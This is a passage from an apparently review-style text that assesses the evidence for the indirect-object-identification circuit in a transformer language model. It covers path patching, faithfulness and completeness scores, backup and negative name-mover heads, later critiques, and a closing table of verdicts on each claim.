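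| Duplicate-token | 3 | At the second "John", look back to the first and signal its position |
| Induction | 4 | Send a similar signal, using what the previous-token heads copied |
| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | Carry the signal to the end of the prompt and turn the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | Copy the name they attend to, usually "Mary" |
| Negative name mover | 2 | Lower the logit of the name they attend to |
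| Backup name mover | 8 | Copy "Mary" when the name movers are missing |

They found the heads with path patching, a technique they introduced to measure one component's effect on another, excluding any effect that passes through heads in between. They paired each prompt with a version containing three unrelated names, such as "When Alice and Tom went to the store, Peter gave a drink to". The procedure for a given head has three steps.

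1. Run the model on both prompts and store the activity of every head.
2. Run the original prompt again with the chosen head set to its activity from the three-name prompt and every other head held at its original activity. Record what reaches the receiver, which can be the final residual stream or an input to a later head.
3. Run the original prompt once more, replace only the receiver's value with the recorded one, let everything after it respond, and measure the logit difference.

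The researchers worked backwards from the answer. They first found the three name movers, then the four heads that most influenced where the name movers attend, and then the heads that supply input to those four.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Researchers knock out a head by replacing its activity with its average over three-name prompts. Let F(S) be the average logit difference after they knock out every head outside a set S. The faithfulness score is |F(M) − F(C)|, where M is the whole model and C is the circuit. The score was 0.46 and the whole model's average logit difference was 3.56, so the circuit kept 87 per cent of that difference.

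For completeness, the researchers removed the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit and the model, and required

|F(C without K) − F(M without K)|

to be small for every K. There are far too many sets to try. With random sets and with whole classes of heads the difference was small, but a search that added one damaging head at a time found sets with a difference of up to 3.09. That is 87 per cent of the original logit difference, by coincidence the same figure as for faithfulness, but here it means failure. One of the sets combined two name movers, two induction heads and a previous-token head, and the researchers couldn't interpret such mixtures.

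The minimality score of a head v, for a suitable choice of K, is

|F(C without K and v) − F(C without K)|

With all four S-inhibition heads removed, the circuit's logit difference was 0.24. Restoring head 7.9 (layer 7, head 9) raised it to 0.92, so this head scores 0.68, or 19 per cent of 3.56. Every head scored at least 1 per cent. The two weakest, backup heads 9.0 and 11.9, scored 0.04 each, and they reached that score only after the researchers had removed all the name movers and negative heads. A head can therefore pass this test without mattering much in the intact model.

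A simpler circuit with half as many heads was about as faithful as the full one, so faithfulness alone could not have justified including the other 13 heads. On the completeness test, the simpler circuit did worse than the full one when the researchers removed random sets or whole classes of heads, but both did similarly badly when the most damaging sets were removed. In their audit, Lin and Liu count this paper among those that use such scores in place of assumptions and run no test that could falsify the claim. The criticism about falsification seems harsh, since the completeness test could have counted against the circuit and did.

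### Use of information

The three-name prompts change everything about the names at once. Heimersheim and Nanda suggest this kind of change for finding all the relevant components, but it can't show which property of the names a head carries. Wang and colleagues therefore replaced the S-inhibition heads' outputs with outputs from prompts that changed the repeated name, its position, or both.

| Information about the repeated name | Logit difference, position kept | Logit difference, position reversed |
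|---|---|---|
| Original name | 3.55 | −0.99 |
| Random name | 2.45 | −1.96 |
| The other name | 1.77 | −3.16 |

Reversing the position alone makes the model prefer "John". The two effects roughly add up to 2.31 × position + 0.99 × name, where each variable is 1 for the original information, −1 for reversed information and 0 for a random name. The formula's average error is 7 per cent of the baseline.

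By Harding's criteria, this is good evidence that the model uses both kinds of information, because the answer changes in the direction the hypothesis predicts and the researchers varied the two properties separately. They did not check what else changed in the heads' outputs, and they say they don't know exactly how the heads encode position. Lengthening the start of the sentence made no difference, so they suspect that the signal encodes the distance between the two occurrences of "John". Makelov's team later found a direction for this signal in the residual stream.

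### Location

The headline figure of 87 per cent depends on how the researchers ablated the rest of the model. Miller and colleagues repeated the test with several reasonable variations. When they ablated individual connections instead of whole heads, the scores rose substantially. When they kept only the connections and token positions in Wang and colleagues' diagram, the median was well over 100 per cent, meaning that the circuit typically favoured the right name more strongly than the full model does. This is worrying because this version of the test best matches the diagram. The scores fell when they ablated at every token position, and also when they replaced activity with values from a single three-name prompt instead of an average.

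The circuit's score also depends on whether one averages across prompts before or after dividing the circuit's logit difference by the model's. Suppose the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 0.5, and the circuit's are 3 and 1. Dividing the circuit's average by the model's gives 2 / 2.25, or 89 per cent. Scoring each prompt separately gives 75 and 200 per cent, which average 137.5 per cent. Wang and colleagues averaged first. When Miller and colleagues scored prompts separately, the scores varied widely, and a few reached tens of thousands of per cent. The circuit therefore matches the model on average but not on many individual prompts.

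Miller and colleagues argue that the choice of ablation partly defines the task, and they don't conclude that one method is right. Replacing activity with its average over three-name prompts preserves the information that a name should come next, so the circuit needn't include the components that work this out. Setting activity to zero would destroy that information, so the circuit would have to supply it.

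The circuit also relies on MLP layers, which Wang and colleagues didn't count as part of it. They left these layers intact when they studied the circuit, and knocking out all but the first reduced the average logit difference to −1.1. The study therefore supports a localisation among attention heads, but provides little evidence about where the rest of the computation happens.

The name movers are not specific to indirect objects. Wang and colleagues found that most of them, including the backups, also promote the next word in repeated sequences of random tokens. *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (2023) reports that the circuit for naming the colour of an object mentioned earlier uses most of the same components. The name movers would probably do badly on the specificity score that Barez and colleagues propose, but that doesn't count against their role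 in this circuit if they copy words in general.

### The backup heads

When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent. Other heads now had a larger direct effect on the answer, and the researchers labelled eight of them backup name movers. They suspected the model had learned to compensate because of dropout, which randomly disables parts of a network during training.

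When Gong and colleagues ranked heads by ablating them one at a time, a backup head placed above another head only 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance.

Much of the compensation seems to come from the negative name movers. Wang and colleagues noticed that these heads worked against "Mary" less after the knockout, and that head 10.7 even began to help. *Copy Suppression* (2023) reports an experiment that replaced only the input that the two negative heads receive from the name movers. The heads had attended more to "Mary" before the replacement, but afterwards they attended almost equally to both names. They evidently suppress a word because earlier heads are already promoting it.

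In 2026, Ahmad and colleagues also applied their graded intervention to this circuit, varying the signal from two name movers, 9.6 and 9.9. As the signal moved from its normal value to the neutral midpoint, head 10.7's contribution to the answer rose by about 0.89, and no other head's rose by more than 0.13. Seven of the ten later heads they examined responded roughly in proportion to the change, so these heads too were probably already reacting to the name movers in the intact model. The evidence covers only ten heads, and the intermediate values they used to check the pattern don't rule out other smooth curves.

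These results cast some doubt on the label "backup". Ahmad and colleagues excluded heads 9.0 and 9.7 because heads in the same layer work in parallel, so neither can respond to 9.6 or 9.9. Nor can they respond to the remaining name mover, 10.0, which is in a later layer. The outputs of 9.0 and 9.7 must therefore be the same before and after the knockout. Their effect on the answer may have grown because later MLPs or the final rescaling responded, but the heads themselves cannot have compensated. Two others on Wang and colleagues' list, 10.1 and 10.6, showed no measurable response in Ahmad and colleagues' main analysis, though they did when contributions were measured differently. There is fairly clear evidence that the other four of the eight heads compensated, but their responses were small.

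### Role

The name movers' role is the best supported. On average, they put 59 per cent of their attention on "Mary", and the more attention they paid to a name, the more they raised its logit. Wang and colleagues also calculated what each head's weights would write if the head attended entirely to a given name. For the name movers, that name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95 per cent of the time, against less than 20 per cent for an average head. A head that only signalled a name's position to later heads would fail this test, so this is the kind of evidence Hu and colleagues ask for.

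There is less evidence for the earlier heads. On random text, two of the duplicate-token heads attend to earlier copies of a word, but the researchers say they lacked time to check in the weights whether these heads compare words and copy positions. They also guessed that the negative heads hedge against confident mistakes. Later experiments on copy suppression give a better-tested account of the negative heads.

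In *Adaptive Circuit Behavior and Generalization in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Nainani, Vaidyanathan and colleagues (2024) tested the algorithm as a whole. They inserted a sentence such as "Mary was happy" so that both names occurred twice. An algorithm that discards repeated names would have no names left. They also tried prompts that mention Mary three times.

| Times the prompt mentions Mary | Model's logit difference | Circuit's logit difference | Circuit / model |
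|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.484 | 3.119 | 0.895 |
| 2 | 2.118 | 2.722 | 1.285 |
| 3 | 1.227 | 3.174 | 2.586 |

The model did worse, as expected from the algorithm, but still favoured "Mary" by about eight to one when that name appeared twice. The circuit did better than the model, and Nainani and colleagues traced this to how the circuit was tested. In the original prompts only "John" is repeated, so the circuit includes connections that carry information about repetition from the second "John" alone. Knocking out everything outside the circuit cuts off the corresponding information from the second "Mary". In the full model, S-inhibition head 8.6 divides its attention about equally between the two repeated names, but in the isolated circuit it attends more than twice as much to "John" as to "Mary".

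The accident also somewhat supports the claim about use. Removing the misleading information about "Mary" makes the right answer more likely, which is roughly what Harding's correct intervention requires, although the knockout also changed much else.

Nainani and colleagues conclude that the circuit generalises surprisingly well, because circuits for the new prompts reuse all 26 heads and add only 10 or 20 connections. They started from the old circuit, so some overlap was guaranteed, but a fresh search with path patching found no important new name movers or inhibition heads. The finding is better evidence for the roles of the heads than for the algorithm. The model also does better when Mary's name comes first, and the algorithm's three steps don't take order into account. Bayat Makou and colleagues cite two further studies that support the same conclusion. One found that the circuit fails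 systematically on some ordinary inputs, and the other, from 2026, found that circuits traced for single prompts fall into several families.

### Organisation

Wang and colleagues intervened on connections as well as on heads, which many circuit studies don't do. When they patched the path from the S-inhibition heads to the part of the name movers that determines where they attend, the name movers' attention moved from "Mary" to the first "John". They also replaced the outputs of the duplicate-token and induction heads, which feed the S-inhibition heads, with outputs from other prompts. Outputs from prompts with altered positions lowered the logit difference at least 88 per cent as much as the same replacement in the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from prompts with a different name in the same position had less than 8 per cent of that effect. The duplicate-token and induction heads therefore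 supply the position and hardly any information about the name, which the S-inhibition heads presumably read directly from the second "John".

This is strong evidence for the main chain, though the researchers acknowledge that they don't understand why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do. Ahmad and colleagues found signs of a further link, in which negative head 11.10 seems to depend on the name movers largely through the other negative head, 10.7. The response of 11.10 to the name movers was irregular until the team also controlled 10.7, and then it became nearly linear.

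Vaidyanathan, Arbour and Mueller (2026) make a more general criticism in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*. They prove that the effect of patching one component includes its interactions with others, and they report that these interactions make some components of this circuit look irrelevant and others look too important.

### Prediction and control

Wang and colleagues used their account of the circuit to design misleading prompts, adding a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle. The model wrongly preferred "John" 23 per cent of the time. When the added sentence mentioned John instead, the rate was only 0.4 per cent, so extra length doesn't explain the errors. The prediction succeeded, but the researchers concede that someone could have found such prompts without knowing the circuit.

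The experiment with the S-inhibition heads is closer to control, since it reversed the model's preference. But Wang and colleagues used it to study the signals and didn't claim it was a practical method. They didn't compare it with rewording the prompt or check how the same change affects the model's behavior on other text.

### The verdicts

The original researchers or their critics published some of these verdicts, and the others come from applying the philosophers' and researchers' criteria to the published results.

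| Claim | Main evidence | Verdict | Source of the verdict | Missing experiment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use: the model uses the position and identity of the repeated name | Altered signals in the S-inhibition heads | Well supported on these prompts | Applying Harding's criteria | Correct the signal on prompts the model gets wrong, leaving other information unchanged |
| Location: 26 heads do most of the work | Faithfulness of 87 per cent; knockouts | The heads matter, but their share of the work depends on the test and the list is incomplete | Published: Wang and colleagues on completeness, Miller and colleagues on faithfulness | Ablate by connection, score each prompt, and include MLPs and control tasks |
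| Role: name movers copy names | Attention; calculation from the weights | Well supported | Applying Hu and colleagues' principles | Patch in different names with predictions fixed in advance |
| Role: eight backup heads take over | Knockout of the name movers | Fairly clear for four heads; impossible for two | Published for the gradual response: Ahmad and colleagues. Applying the criteria for the count | Vary all three name movers by degrees and record each backup's own output |
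| Role: the circuit discards repeated names | Prompts that repeat both names | Too simple | Published: Nainani and colleagues | Intervene on the heads that may choose between two repeated names |
| Organisation: the heads form the proposed chain | Path patching; altered signals at two stages | Main chain well supported, full diagram incomplete | Applying Hu and colleagues' principles; published for interactions: Vaidyanathan and colleagues | Patch several connections together, including those through MLPs |
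| Control: knowing the circuit helps to predict or change answers | Misleading prompts; reversed signals | Modest for prediction, untested as a practical method | Published for prediction: Wang and colleagues. Applying Lamsiyah and colleagues' criteria for control | Repair errors on new prompts, compare with rewording, and measure side effects |
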